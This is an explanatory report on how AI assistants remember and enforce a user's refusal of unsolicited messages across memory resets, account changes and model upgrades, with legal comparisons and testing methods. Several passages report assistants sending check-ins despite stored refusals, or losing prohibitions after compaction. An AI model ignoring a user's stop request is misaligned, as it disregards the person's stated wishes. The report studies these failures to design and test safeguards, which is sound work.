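OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so the owner can find out what is stored and what is switched off by reading a few files, which a dot's user can't do. A typed request goes into the conversation and may end up in a memory file or the checklist, where the owner can read the exact words. Writing "no check-ins" in a memory file doesn't change the wake-up interval in the configuration, so an owner who wants both protections has to set each one separately.

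A developer could use permission settings or hooks to block a messaging tool in Anthropic's Claude Code, but it's a coding agent, so few people will need to stop it from sending personal check-ins. Claude Duet is the Anthropic product that needs an off switch, because it decides for itself when to message users. Where it will store a request to stop is unconfirmed.

Google has a control that lets users keep specific information from resurfacing, which limits the topics that come up. It isn't evidence that Gemini has a switch for proactive messages, or that typing a refusal would change such a switch.

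The most important missing information is about Muse, because Digital Trends and Engadget both treat it as a direct rival to dots. Muse can act between conversations, so the same four questions are worth asking about it, but none of the answers are confirmed.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that none of the sources named for a product settles the question. The product may still have the control.

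| Product and date | Where a typed request goes | Switch for proactive messages | What else the switch turns off | Can the user see the stored request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June to October 2026 | Memory profile or saved memories; the user can also write it in custom instructions | Pause or delete each scheduled task; one switch for everything unconfirmed | Only that task | Partly in the memory summary; fully for saved memories and custom instructions |
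| ChatGPT Pulse, retired about 1 July 2026 | Feedback for the next day's updates | "Reference memories in Suggestions", no longer useful for this | Use of memories in all proactive suggestions | Yes, in the feedback history |
| OpenAI dots, September to December 2026 | The dot's memory; the user can also write it in the dot's instructions | Pause the dot; a switch covering every channel while it keeps working unconfirmed | The dot's other work, but perhaps not separately scheduled or delegated tasks | Not in memory; yes in the instructions |
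| OpenClaw, 2026 | Conversation, memory files or checklist | Wake-up interval set to zero, or no delivery destination | With the interval at zero, every check on the same wake-up | Yes, by opening the files |
| Claude Duet, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini, 2026 | Unconfirmed; a separate control covers unwanted topics | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
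| Meta Muse, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

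## Keeping the preference through memory resets and account changes

Suppose the flight in the example leaves on 20 July. On 10 June, the user clears the assistant's memory because the assistant keeps mentioning a job they have left. They are probably not thinking about what they said in March: "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes."

If the assistant kept that request as a memory entry, the reset deletes it along with the job. On 11 June a timer starts the model, which finds no instruction against messaging and sends the user "Anything you need today?" The reset may also delete the flight watch, as resetting an OpenAI dot, for example, removes its scheduled tasks. If it does, the user hears nothing when the airline moves the departure three hours earlier on 15 July.

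A separate record prevents only the first of these failures. On 11 June, check-ins are still switched off, so the send gate drops the draft. The gate would also still allow a flight notice, but some task has to look up the flight to produce one. That task needs the booking details, which the reset may have deleted. A good reset screen therefore prompts the user about the flight watch before removing it.

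Marketing software already keeps refusals in a separate record. Adobe's *Durable Unsubscribe* describes how Marketo, its email marketing product, stores each unsubscribe in a master table as well as on the person's record. If a company deletes the person and later adds the same address, Marketo checks the table and marks the new record as unsubscribed. Marketo's "Block Listed" field doesn't survive deletion. Adobe's *Are There Other Durable Fields Besides Unsubscribe?* explains that Marketo stores the block with the rest of the person's data rather than in the separate database it uses for unsubscribes.

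### Events that erase the preference or detach it

A reset erases the preference. Other events leave it intact but break its link to the person, the device or the kind of message.

| Event | What can go wrong | What a sound design does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reset | The refusal disappears with everything else | Keeps the refusal outside memory and shows the user that it still applies |
| Memory switched off | The model can no longer read the refusal | Applies the setting anyway, since blocking a message needs no personalization |
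| Agent deleted and recreated | The new agent starts with the default settings | Ties the refusal to the user's account, so every new agent inherits it |
| App reinstalled | The phone's settings for the app disappear, and the app asks for permission again | Reads the refusal from the company's server |
| New phone number | The refusal stays with the old number | Applies the refusal to every number and address on the account |
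| Accounts merged | One account's defaults overwrite the other's refusal | Gives a choice the user made priority over a default |
| Backup restored | Settings go back to a date before the request | Reapplies later changes before sending anything |
| Feature renamed | The stored label no longer matches any message | Maps the old label to the new one first |

In ChatGPT, turning memory off is milder than a reset because past chats stay in the history. OpenAI warns that if the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. These could include the user's March request not to be contacted, but also a January remark about enjoying a morning message.

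A recreated agent should inherit the user's do-not-contact preference, but a user may also create a second agent because they want it to message them. Someone who sets up a running coach with a daily message has permitted that message. The preference should still apply to everything else, including check-ins from the older agent.

After a reinstall, the user may tap "Allow" when the phone asks about notifications. This lets the app show alerts, which the user needs for the flight notice, but the product shouldn't treat it as a request for check-ins.

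A do-not-contact preference can easily be lost when a user changes their phone number or email address. In *Do not re-subscribe updated email addresses by default*, a 2018 thread on Adobe's user forum, a customer complained that Marketo re-subscribed people who had unsubscribed when their email address changed. The customer pointed out that marketers use the field to record what a person wants, regardless of their address. Tying the preference to the account avoids this problem. It also avoids blocking messages to a phone number's new owner, who never asked for them to stop.

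Suppose the user merges the personal account that holds the March refusal into a work account whose settings they never touched. Check-ins are on in the work account only because the company chose that default, so the refusal should override it. If the user had turned check-ins on at work in May, the later choice shouldn't automatically apply, because the user made each choice for a different account. The product should keep check-ins off and ask the user on the merge screen. It shouldn't switch everything off, because that would also remove the flight exception.

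Restoring a backup can erase a do-not-contact request even if nobody changes the settings. If a database fails in June and the company restores a copy from 1 March, a request made on 3 March is lost. The company needs to store a log of preference changes separately from the backup and replay it before the gate allows any proactive messages.

The same restore would bring back the job that the user deleted on 10 June. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts in *Right to erasure* that deleted data may remain in backups until the company overwrites them, provided the company puts the data "beyond use". To keep it beyond use after a restore, the company has to know what the user had deleted, so honoring a deletion also requires keeping a small record of it.

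If the gate allows only messages on a permitted list, renaming a feature is more likely to block messages the user wants than to let through ones they refused. When developers split `check_in` into `wellness` and `productivity`, both stay blocked because neither is on the list. But when they rename `flight_change` to `travel_update`, the gate drops the flight notice because the new name isn't on the list either. If they combine check-ins and flight changes into a single "Updates" switch, the user can't use it to block one and allow the other, as the March request requires. The gate can still keep two labels internally, even if the settings page shows one.

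### Suppression lists

Deleting everything about a person also deletes the record of their request not to be contacted. Direct marketers handle this problem with suppression lists, which are minimal records of people they must not contact.

The ICO's *Respect people's preferences* uses an example to show why a company needs to keep a record of refusals. A company makes a sales call to someone who asks it not to call again, so it deletes their number. A few months later, it buys a list that includes the same number and calls again, which breaks the law because the person had already refused. If the company had kept the number on a suppression list, it could have checked the purchased list against it and skipped that number.

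The law doesn't require a suppression list, but the ICO recommends one. It says the company must keep only what it needs to respect the refusal, and should mark the data clearly so that nobody uses it for marketing. The ICO doesn't count keeping the list as a marketing use, since the list's purpose is to obey the objection. People therefore have no automatic right to have their entry deleted. If a customer objects to marketing and also asks for erasure, the company can delete everything except that entry.

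The do-not-contact list has to reach everyone who sends messages on the company's behalf. In *Database practice suppression*, the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, asks advertisers to make sure that outside suppliers respect it too. Assistants also have such suppliers. For example, Linq helps OpenAI deliver texts from its Dot agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026). If a supplier can release queued or retried messages on its own, a check-in could go out after the user has asked not to be contacted.

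The largest American example is the National Do Not Call Registry, where people list numbers that telemarketers may not call. It has more than 258 million active registrations, according to the FTC's *Do-Not-Call Registry Fee Extension Act of 2007 Biennial Report to Congress* (2025). A telemarketer that claims the legal defence for accidental calls must show, among other things, that it used a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old. An assistant has no reason to rely on a copy that old, because its gate can read the current record before each message.

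### How long the law protects a refusal

American rules for telephone calls and marketing email protect refusals for different lengths of time. The telephone rules are in *Delivery restrictions*, cited here as it stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, a continuously updated online copy of federal regulations that isn't the official legal edition. The email rules come from the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, found in the U.S. Code under *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022).

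| Kind of refusal | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to one company not to call (US) | Five years | The five years running out |
| National Do Not Call Registry (US) | Indefinitely | The person cancelling, or the administrator removing the number |
| Opt-out from one sender's marketing email (US) | No time limit | The person's later express consent |
| Objection to direct marketing (UK) | No time limit in the ICO's guidance | The person withdrawing the objection or later agreeing to marketing |

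Callers and email senders have up to ten business days to act on an opt-out. That delay may have suited companies that passed lists around by hand. An assistant can change a setting in under a second, so its user can reasonably expect an opt-out to apply to the next check-in.

A five-year limit is also a poor model for an assistant. A time limit makes some sense for phone numbers, which change hands, but an account normally stays with the same person. The arrival of 3 March 2031 is no reason to think the user in the example will want check-ins again.

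### How far these laws reach an assistant's messages

Most of these rules concern selling, and a message like "Anything you need today?" may not count as selling. CAN-SPAM applies to email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. It doesn't cover notifications in an app, and it exempts messages that deliver a service the recipient is entitled to under an earlier transaction. If someone pays for an assistant that checks in, its maker could argue that an emailed check-in is the service. That argument would be harder to make for an email urging the same person to upgrade.

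The five-year telephone rule covers telemarketing, which means calls and messages meant to encourage a purchase, rental or investment. It also covers some calls to home lines that use an artificial voice and sell nothing. An exemption lets companies make up to three of these calls in 30 days without consent if they honour requests to stop. An assistant that phones a landline with a friendly question could fall under the rule if its maker relied on that exemption. If the user had agreed to the calls, the maker wouldn't need the exemption, and the separate rules on withdrawing consent would matter more.

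British law defines direct marketing more broadly, as advertising or marketing material directed to particular people "by whatever means", so a message inside an app can qualify. The ICO's *Identify direct marketing* gives the example of a gym that phones a customer about a failed payment. This is a service call, but if the caller also describes the gym's personal training, the whole call becomes marketing. By the same reasoning, a flight notice that ends with an offer of a better subscription would be marketing.

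A check-in is harder to classify. The ICO considers a message likely to be marketing if it actively encourages people to use a particular service, and it looks at context as well as tone. A check-in meant to bring a lapsed user back to the app fits that description fairly well, and better than a question about yesterday's interview from an assistant the user chose partly for such questions. The ICO's examples involve gyms, hotels and phone companies, so it is uncertain how the test applies to assistants.

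The user's right to object is stronger when the contact is direct marketing. *Article 21 Right to object* of the UK GDPR, the data protection law Britain kept from the EU, lets people object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing (paragraph 2). The ICO's *Right to object* describes this right as absolute, meaning the company can't refuse. Paragraph 1 covers other uses, but only if the company relies on its legitimate interests or on a public task. The person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data* describes the same stronger right for marketing under the EU's GDPR.

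An assistant that writes a check-in from someone's calendar and past chats uses personal data, so Article 21 could apply even when the check-in isn't a sales message. But if the company's legal basis is its contract with the user, Article 21(1) gives the user no right to object. If the basis is consent, the user can withdraw it, and the ICO requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

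These laws therefore firmly protect the user in the example from advertising, but it is uncertain whether they cover check-ins. The suppression list is still a good design for both, because the risk of forgetting a refusal is the same for either kind of message.

### The promise to forget

Someone who presses a button marked "Delete everything" can reasonably object if the company keeps something. The record may also be revealing. For example, "No check-ins, and never about my father" exposes a family problem, and a user might press the button precisely to erase that record. Users may also worry that a company that keeps one useful thing after a deletion will find others to keep.

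Much of this objection disappears if the company keeps only what blocking requires. For the March request, the gate needs an account identifier, the one permitted kind of message, any expiry date, and the date of the refusal, which helps resolve conflicts after a merge or a restored backup. It doesn't need the user's exact words or the booking. But the model uses those words to avoid ending an ordinary answer with a check-in, and they are the only record of the forbidden subject. If the company deletes them, the model could bring up the father again after a reset. The user should be able to keep them, but the product shouldn't do so without asking.

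When the user resets memory but keeps the account, the company still holds an email address and perhaps payment details, so keeping "check-ins: off" adds little to what it knows. If the user deletes the account, the assistant has nobody to write to, so the company can delete the messaging preference. It may still need a suppression entry for its own marketing, in case the address turns up again on a list.

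A company can store a scrambled version of the address, called a hash, and compare the hashes of new addresses with it. Hashing protects phone numbers less than it seems to, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, few enough for a computer to hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation helps, as long as the company stores the key separately from the hashes.

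The company also must not use the record for any other purpose. A team trying to predict who will cancel would want a list of people who refused check-ins, and a model could treat the refusal as a sign that the user is unfriendly. CAN-SPAM forbids senders from selling or transferring the address of someone who has opted out, except to comply with the law. The company can go further by letting only the send gate and the settings page read the record.

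The reset screen is the best place to resolve any remaining doubt, because the user is already there and deciding what to delete. It might read:

> This deletes everything the assistant remembers about you. Unsolicited messages are off and will stay off. Your flight alert will be deleted unless you choose to keep it.

One button beside it would keep the alert, and another would delete the do-not-contact preference too. The second button should state the result plainly, for example "Check-ins may start again." If the user ignores both buttons, the do-not-contact preference stays. Most people clearing a memory want less attention from the assistant, and anyone who wants check-ins back can switch them on later.

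OpenAI already makes narrow, disclosed exceptions to its memory controls. ChatGPT can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Keeping a do-not-contact preference after a memory reset is easier to justify than these exceptions, which users may not welcome, because the user asked not to be contacted.

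A product can avoid most of the conflict between deleting a user's data and remembering their refusal by sending no proactive messages until the user asks for some. Deleting everything then deletes the user's permission too, so the messages stop. A refusal needs to survive a reset only if the product sends proactive messages by default. Even an opt-in product might keep a record that the user has said no, so that it doesn't offer them daily check-ins after the reset.

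### What ends the preference

A refusal should last until the user explicitly chooses to resume contact or an expiry date they agreed to arrives. Writing to the assistant again doesn't count as choosing to resume. The user in the example will keep asking about restaurants and train times, but that doesn't mean they want the assistant to message them unprompted at 2 p.m.

Under marketing rules, an opt-out also survives later dealings with the company. In the United States, a company may normally call a customer for up to 18 months after a purchase, even if the number is on the national registry. Under the telephone rules, a request not to call ends that permission "even if the subscriber continues to do business with the seller." The ICO goes by a person's most recent wish, but doesn't count a later failure to opt out as a change of mind. In the United States, a company may resume sending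 marketing email only if the person gives express consent after opting out.

When someone who has opted out later makes an explicit choice to receive something, that choice should reopen only the contact it covers. *Durable Unsubscribed dilemma* (Leticia_DoPrado, 2018) describes a contact who unsubscribed, was later deleted from Marketo, and then signed up for a webinar. Marketo recreated the contact and immediately unsubscribed them again. The lasting unsubscribe record had worked as intended, but the marketer was unsure how to email someone who had just signed up for something.

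Users who have refused check-ins will often ask for a specific message later. For example, a month after refusing, a user says, "Remind me at eight to take my pills." The product should add that reminder to the list of permitted messages and leave check-ins off. If it blocked the reminder, the user could miss a dose. Turning check-ins back on would teach the user that asking for anything restarts them.

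### Asking the user to reconsider

A user who refused check-ins during a bad week might welcome them months later but never think to look in the settings. This gives the developer some reason to ask whether the user wants messages again, but the message asking would itself be unsolicited.

The ICO rules out contacting people who have opted out of direct marketing to ask whether they have changed their minds. A hotel that emails past guests to ask if they would like special offers is marketing to them. When a company confirms an opt-out, it may mention how to subscribe again. It may also add a minor reminder about preferences to a message sent for another reason, such as an annual statement, as long as the reminder doesn't encourage the person to change them.

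Likewise, an assistant should never write first to ask about the refusal. It can answer when the user raises the subject, for example by asking why no reminder came, and it can ask on screen when a reset or an account merger forces a decision. Beyond that, one neutral line a year at the end of an ordinary reply seems enough: "Unsolicited messages are off. You can change this in settings." The ICO doesn't specify how often to send reminders, so once a year is a judgement based on its example of the annual statement.

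The limit on reminders has to apply to the whole product. If five features may each ask once a quarter, the user can get 20 requests a year. Software can prevent this by storing the date of the last reminder with the refusal and checking it before any feature asks. That date also has to survive a reset, or clearing the memory would start the reminders again.

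## Checking over months that the preference still holds

To test whether a stop request lasts, a tester needs a rule that settles, for any single message, whether the assistant should have sent it:

> Once a stop request takes effect, the assistant sends no message covered by the request, on any channel, until the user lifts the request or it expires.

The request takes effect when the user sends it, allowing perhaps a minute for the software to save it. A check-in already queued is a violation if it goes out that evening. "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes" covers every proactive message except notices about the booked flight. A message that arrives silently still counts, because the user will find it in the app. A reply to something the user wrote doesn't count, even if it ends by asking how the interview went. Testers should count check-in questions in replies separately,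 because the send gate can't catch them and a combined total wouldn't show which part of the system failed.

An assistant that crashed on 4 March and never ran again would still obey this rule, so the test needs a second rule for the exception. When the booked flight changes, the user must receive a notice in time for it to be useful, say within five minutes.

### The record, the sender and the messages

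A tester has to check separately that the record exists, that whatever sends the messages reads it, and that no covered message goes out, because a system can pass one check and fail another.

The tester should check the record by reading the database or memory file directly, not by asking the assistant. An assistant that always answers yes to "Did I tell you to stop checking in?" would look reliable if it were tested only with users who had made that request. *eMEM* (2026), which tests a memory system for robots, balances its yes/no questions with items the robot never saw. Similarly, the tester should also check the accounts of users who never made a stop request, where the record should be absent.

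To check that the sender reads the record, the tester runs the same trigger with check-ins on, with check-ins off, and with the record unreadable. The trigger should produce a message only in the first case. If it produces one in all three, the sender is not reading the record.

*A Life of Its Own* shows why confirming that the preference still holds needs its own check. Its inspection of twelve open-source projects found that they handled refusals very differently. In N.E.K.O, a companion app, declining a game only makes the next invitation wait longer. The assistant GAIA has a prompt instruction not to repeat declined offers, so the refusal holds only if the model complies. Miru, another companion app, records the user's reactions to earlier messages in its notes on the relationship. It also has code that can block a message, but the condition described is whether the user has been active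 recently. A tester who found the refusal in Miru's notes would still have to show that it stops any messages.

If the request is stored as text, the equivalent check is whether that text was in the model's input when it wrote to the user. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests this by planting a personal fact in a conversation and continuing for 38 more sessions. It then scores whether the fact reached the model, without looking at the model's answer, and separately scores whether the answer used the fact. A developer can tell from the two scores whether to repair the memory search or the model's instructions.

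A correct answer to "Do you remember that I don't want check-ins?" doesn't show that the assistant complies, so *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) scores recall and compliance separately.

For the last check, the tester gives each simulated user a real phone number, inbox and app login, and counts the messages that arrive there. The gate's log isn't enough, because it won't include messages that bypassed the gate.

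### Running four months in about a day

Waiting four months before each release is impractical, so the test needs a simulated clock. Everything that uses the date has to read that clock, including the scheduler, the quiet hours and the expiry field. If the scheduler keeps using real time, no wake-ups will occur during the simulated months, and the test will find no messages whether or not the preference still holds.

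*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a test environment that comes close to what is needed. Four simulated users each have 99 sessions with an assistant over four months of simulated time. The assistant's tools hide any record that arrives after the current simulated date, so the assistant can't read June's email in March. A live session takes 10 to 20 minutes, so one user's four months take roughly 16 to 31 hours of computer time.

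In a similar test for the flight example, one group of simulated users could make the full request on 3 March, and a matched group could say only "Write if my flight changes."

| Simulated date | What happens | Users who asked for quiet | Matched users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A quiet afternoon | Check-in likely | Check-in likely |
| 3 March | The request, with a check-in already in the queue | No check-in | The queued check-in |
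| March to May | Ordinary chats, several compactions, a job interview, a week without contact | No check-ins | Several check-ins |
| 10 June | Memory reset | Notice on the reset screen that messages stay off | Ordinary reset screen |
| 11 June | A quiet afternoon | No check-in | Check-in likely |
| 24 June | Upgrade to a new model, then another quiet afternoon | No check-in | Check-in likely |
| 15 July | The airline moves the departure | Flight notice | Flight notice |
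| 21 July | The day after the flight lands | No check-in | "How was the trip?" |

The last row checks whether the system gave the refusal and its exception the same expiry date. A full test would also include other events that can erase or detach a preference, such as restoring a backup or merging accounts.

A test that simulates months of use needs to include realistic amounts of conversation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested how well models followed formatting rules during a long debugging session. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context window, while the number of turns by itself made almost no difference. A test that only advances the date would leave the context window nearly empty and miss this effect.

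The test should also run longer than the maximum time the product allows between messages to the user. In Yang's framework, the deadline for the next message restarts after every message the user sees. A product with a 30-day limit could pass a three-week test and then message the user on day 31. Yang's design also lets users pause unprompted messages while still getting answers, so the test should check that the assistant still replies to ordinary questions.

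**Planted occasions** are moments when the assistant would normally write, such as the interview or the week without contact. Before each scored decision at these moments, MemPABench copies the state of the simulated world and the assistant's memory, runs the decision on the copy, and then discards the copy. Otherwise, the simulated user could complain about an unwanted check-in, and the assistant could save the complaint. The later months would then test a recent request instead of the one made in March.

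MemPABench's copies leave out the raw conversation from earlier sessions. A test of a real product should copy that too, along with any queued messages and scheduled jobs, because an old check-in job is one of the most likely causes of a violation.

The test occasions should be the same every month. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) first compared agents with and without memory on identical streams of email, counting unsafe responses as they accumulated. The agents with memory gave more unsafe responses, but the mix of emails also changed over time, so it was unclear from the curves whether growing memory was the cause. The study then ran a fixed set of test cases against snapshots of memory taken at different points. Likewise, if a stop request seems to weaken in July, the tester should first check whether July just had more interviews.

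### Why silence needs a comparison

Suppose an assistant with no working stop request would write on a given occasion with probability *q*. The chance that it stays silent through *k* occasions anyway, if they are independent, is

(1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q* is 85%, an assistant that had lost the request would stay silent on three occasions in a row only 0.3% of the time, so three silences are good evidence that the request is working. But if *q* is 5%, that assistant would stay silent through 20 occasions 36% of the time, so silence is much weaker evidence. The matched group is there to measure *q*.

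Li and colleagues provide some evidence on what *q* might be. They had four models with no memory of the user choose between contacting the user about a relevant event and staying silent. The models chose contact in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. However, the test forced a choice about a real event, and an assistant may have much less reason to write on an ordinary day.

A tester can't create the matched group afterwards by deleting the stop request from a finished log. Wang and colleagues had this problem with coding sessions whose instructions already contained constraints. The agent had worked under those constraints throughout and sometimes repeated them, so their effects remained in the history after the original sentence was removed. In the flight example, the log would still contain three months in which nobody received a check-in or reacted to one. The matched users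 need their own months of history, with the same events but no stop request.

If the matched users also stop getting check-ins after the model upgrade, the new model may be sending fewer messages in general, so the silence in both groups doesn't show whether the stop request still holds. The tester should then plant stronger occasions for check-ins until the matched group receives messages again.

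### Testing that the flight notice arrives

A system that learned the refusal too broadly would pass every test for unwanted messages but fail the user on 15 July. In MemPABench, the memory system that did best overall kept its notes in a file that the model read in full. When a user's preferences differed between work and personal matters, the model with this system applied one context's preference to both in 27% of cases, compared with 6% when it had no memory. A model could similarly apply a request to stop work messages to family reminders. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for a related fault, in which a stored memory affects a conversation where it doesn't belong.

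*When2Talk* (2026), a study of talking assistants in cars, found that passengers considered a delayed message about as useful as an immediate one when the information was still relevant. An assistant that said nothing interrupted less but withheld explanations that passengers valued. In two of the three situations that called for silence, the study didn't find silence to be the more appropriate choice. These results are a reason to score the permitted notice as carefully as the forbidden ones, including how late it was. They don't justify overriding someone who has asked for silence, because these passengers hadn't.

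The two halves of the request also need separate scores because models may handle them differently. Gamage compared rules that require something, such as including an incident number in every answer, with rules that forbid something, such as using bullet points. With extra tool descriptions filling the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules of either kind.

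"Only write if my flight changes" contains a requirement, and "stop checking in on me" is a prohibition. If prohibitions decay faster than requirements here too, a flight notice that arrives on time doesn't show that the assistant still honors the refusal, and a dashboard that averages the two could keep showing good results after the refusal has begun to fail. Gamage tested formatting rules, not contact preferences, so it is still unknown whether other prohibitions decay at the same rate. The difference between models is a reason to repeat the whole test after every upgrade, even if the new model is better in general.

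### How Wang and colleagues measure compliance

If the request is stored as text, a tester can use a method from Wang and colleagues to measure how much of its effect is lost in compaction. For each constraint, they wrote a question with two possible answers, one that obeys the constraint and one that breaks it, and shuffled the order of the answers. For a rule about showing drafts before sending, the answers might be to show the draft or to send the email. The compliance rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that obeys the constraint.

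The model answers after reading one of four histories:

- The full history, including the constraint.
- The full history without the constraint.
- A summary of the history that included the constraint.
- A summary of the history without it, followed by the constraint just before the question.

The version without the constraint measures what the model would do anyway. The version with the constraint at the end gives the upper bound, because the model has just read it. Effective retention compares the summary with these two:

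effective retention = (compacted − no constraint) / (upper bound − no constraint)

A result of 1 means that compaction did no harm to compliance, and 0 means that the constraint might as well never have existed.

The models scored roughly 54% after compaction, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The formula subtracts the answers the model would have got right without knowing the constraint. It uses the model's measured rate of correct answers without the constraint instead of a flat 50%, because a cautious model may prefer to show drafts even when nobody has asked it to.

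The published averages for agent runs imply a rate of about 47% without the constraint. With compliance of 54.4% after ordinary compaction and an upper bound of 98.4%, effective retention was therefore roughly

(54.4 − 47) / (98.4 − 47) ≈ 0.14

This is only an estimate, since the published figures are rounded averages over several compaction methods. It is fairly close to a separate count, in which 11.6% of the constraints were still present in the summaries.

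The same formula works for check-ins if compliance means staying silent on a planted occasion. Suppose the matched users hear nothing on 15% of occasions, users whose request the software repeats before every wake-up hear nothing on 97%, and users whose request has gone through compaction hear nothing on 40%. Effective retention is then (40 − 15) / (97 − 15), or about 30%, so reporting only the 40% would overstate how well the memory works.

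Effective retention measures the harm done by compaction, not how often the assistant obeys. On chats, the upper bound on compliance was 94.4%, so even with a perfect summary, which would score 1, the model would still choose the forbidden answer more than once in twenty questions. The do-not-contact rule allows no violations, so a tester should report the raw count of violations next to the ratio.

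The question format may also make the models look better than they are. One printed example, taken from a GitHub issue, ends with the question of which behaviour is correct given the user's instructions. The model can infer from this that relevant instructions exist, but a scheduled wake-up contains no such hint. However, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that could write freely and use tools, and found the same pattern of loss.

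More importantly for a preference that should last for months, they test one compaction at a time rather than a complete session, so their scores don't measure how losses combine across compactions, resets and upgrades.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Most tests of assistant memory check whether the assistant can find a fact or adapt an answer. PrefEval, published in 2025, was an early test of standing preferences. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) says it measures whether a model infers, remembers and follows preferences that a user expressed earlier in a long conversation. Wang and colleagues note that models did worse even when only a few turns separated the preference from the next question. PrefEval's preferences concern the content of answers, so the test always gives the model a question to answer.

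Other benchmarks from this period contain few changes of preference. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), LongMemEval applies updates over at most two sessions before the test question, and PersonaMem over at most three. A user who enjoys morning messages in January, refuses them in March and asks for a pill reminder in April exceeds LongMemEval's limit. *MemoryCD* (2026) says that most synthetic benchmarks only partly cover long spans of time and often reduce memory to retrieving facts. Newer tests combine memory with action. Du describes one, MemoryArena, in which agents with active memory completed over 80% of linked tasks across sessions, compared with about 45% for agents with only a long context window.

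Another group of benchmarks tests proactive behaviour, mostly by assessing whether an intervention was a good idea. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* lists unclear user intent, notifications that need no immediate action, and missing details as reasons for an assistant to wait, but doesn't list a user's refusal. *HALO* (2026) uses people's judgments of whether they would accept an assistant's interventions. In conversations the user started, *ProactBench* (2026) scores whether a reply addresses a need the user implied but didn't state.

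| Benchmark | What it scores | Does it test a remembered wish not to be contacted? |
|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | Answers that follow earlier preferences | No |
| LongMemEval | Recall and updated facts across sessions | No |
| PersonaMem | Answers that fit a changing user profile | No |
| Proactive Agent Research Environment | When to propose a task or wait | No stop request among the reasons to wait |
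| HALO | Whether people accept each intervention | No, it judges interventions one by one |
| ProactBench | Unstated needs within a conversation | No |
| MemPABench | 14 preferences about how the assistant behaves | Yes, but users never state it as a lasting request |

MemPABench is the only one of these that tests whether an assistant remembers how a user feels about unsolicited contact. One of the 14 preferences it covers is "Proactive Outreach". When this preference is set to low, the assistant should stay silent when a relevant event occurs and let the user find out on their own. The assistant has to infer the setting from the user's reactions.

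A memory system can store a refusal but fail to retrieve it when the assistant next decides whether to make contact. In one case, a simulated user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted at work. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only the file-based one supplied it to the model at the next decision about contact, and the model chose to stay silent. With the three search-based systems, the model chose to make contact. One of these had retrieved the old reminder but not the user's objection to it.

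This seems to be typical of the search-based systems. Li and colleagues had readers inspect the model's input before a sample of decisions about all kinds of preferences. An applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 inputs from the search-based systems and in 60 of 111 from the file. When the researchers gave the model the correct setting directly, it chose correctly at least 96% of the time. That is encouraging for products that insert the stored request into every run, but the researchers required the model to choose a setting explicitly through a tool, and an ordinary wake-up doesn't require it to decide whether contact is welcome.

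The evidence on outreach is also thin. It comes from eight final situations (four users in two contexts each), repeated three times per model. The simulated users never say "stop messaging me", because the benchmark forbids them to announce a lasting preference unless a reaction prompts it. None of their planned changes of mind concerns outreach. So no benchmark here tests the whole case of a user who says stop, goes through months of chats, a reset and an upgrade, and should still receive no messages except the flight notice.

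### How many clean months are enough

Suppose a tester runs 300 simulated users for a month each and finds no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. If each user-month has a violation with probability *p*, and they are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* user-months is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

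(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 user-months, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% a month, which compounds to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year. So even with no failures in the test, the assistant could still violate the do-not-contact preference of about one user in nine within a year.

| Clean user-months | Upper bound per month | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
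| 100 | 3.0% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 3,600 | 0.08% | 1.0% |

To show that fewer than 1% of users a year will get an unwanted message, the tester needs about 3,600 user-months without a violation. At MemPABench's speed, that would take 14,000 to 28,000 hours of computer time, or about six to twelve days with 100 simulations running at once. A company with a popular assistant can run this test before a major release, but probably not before every small one. If there is one violation and the tester puts it down to chance, having found no cause to fix, the test needs about 5,700 user-months instead.

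A user-month should count only if it includes planted occasions for the assistant to write to the user. Three hundred months in which the assistant had no reason to write would satisfy the formula without showing whether the preference still holds.

The larger problem is that simulated users aren't independent, because they share the same code, the same model and often the same settings database. If a developer renames a label and the gate stops recognizing refusals, every user who asked for quiet starts getting check-ins on the same day. If that bug is absent on the day of the test, all 3,600 user-months are clean, but they amount to a single observation for this kind of failure.

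Statisticians adjust for such links with an effective sample size. If every pair of *n* results has a correlation of *ρ*, the results carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 3,600 user-months and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 97, and the upper bound rises from 1% a year to about 31%. The formula is rough for rare events and nobody knows the true correlation, but even a weak link between users removes most of the benefit of a large test.

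Li and colleagues deal with a milder version of the problem. They ran each test case three times on four models and kept all twelve results from a case together when calculating margins of error. This avoids treating repeats as new evidence, but it doesn't help with a bug that affects every case.

For shared bugs, releases are the more useful unit to count. After twelve releases without a shared bug, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 22% on the chance that the next release has one. No company will ship enough releases to bring that bound below 1%, so the evidence has to come from something other than counting.

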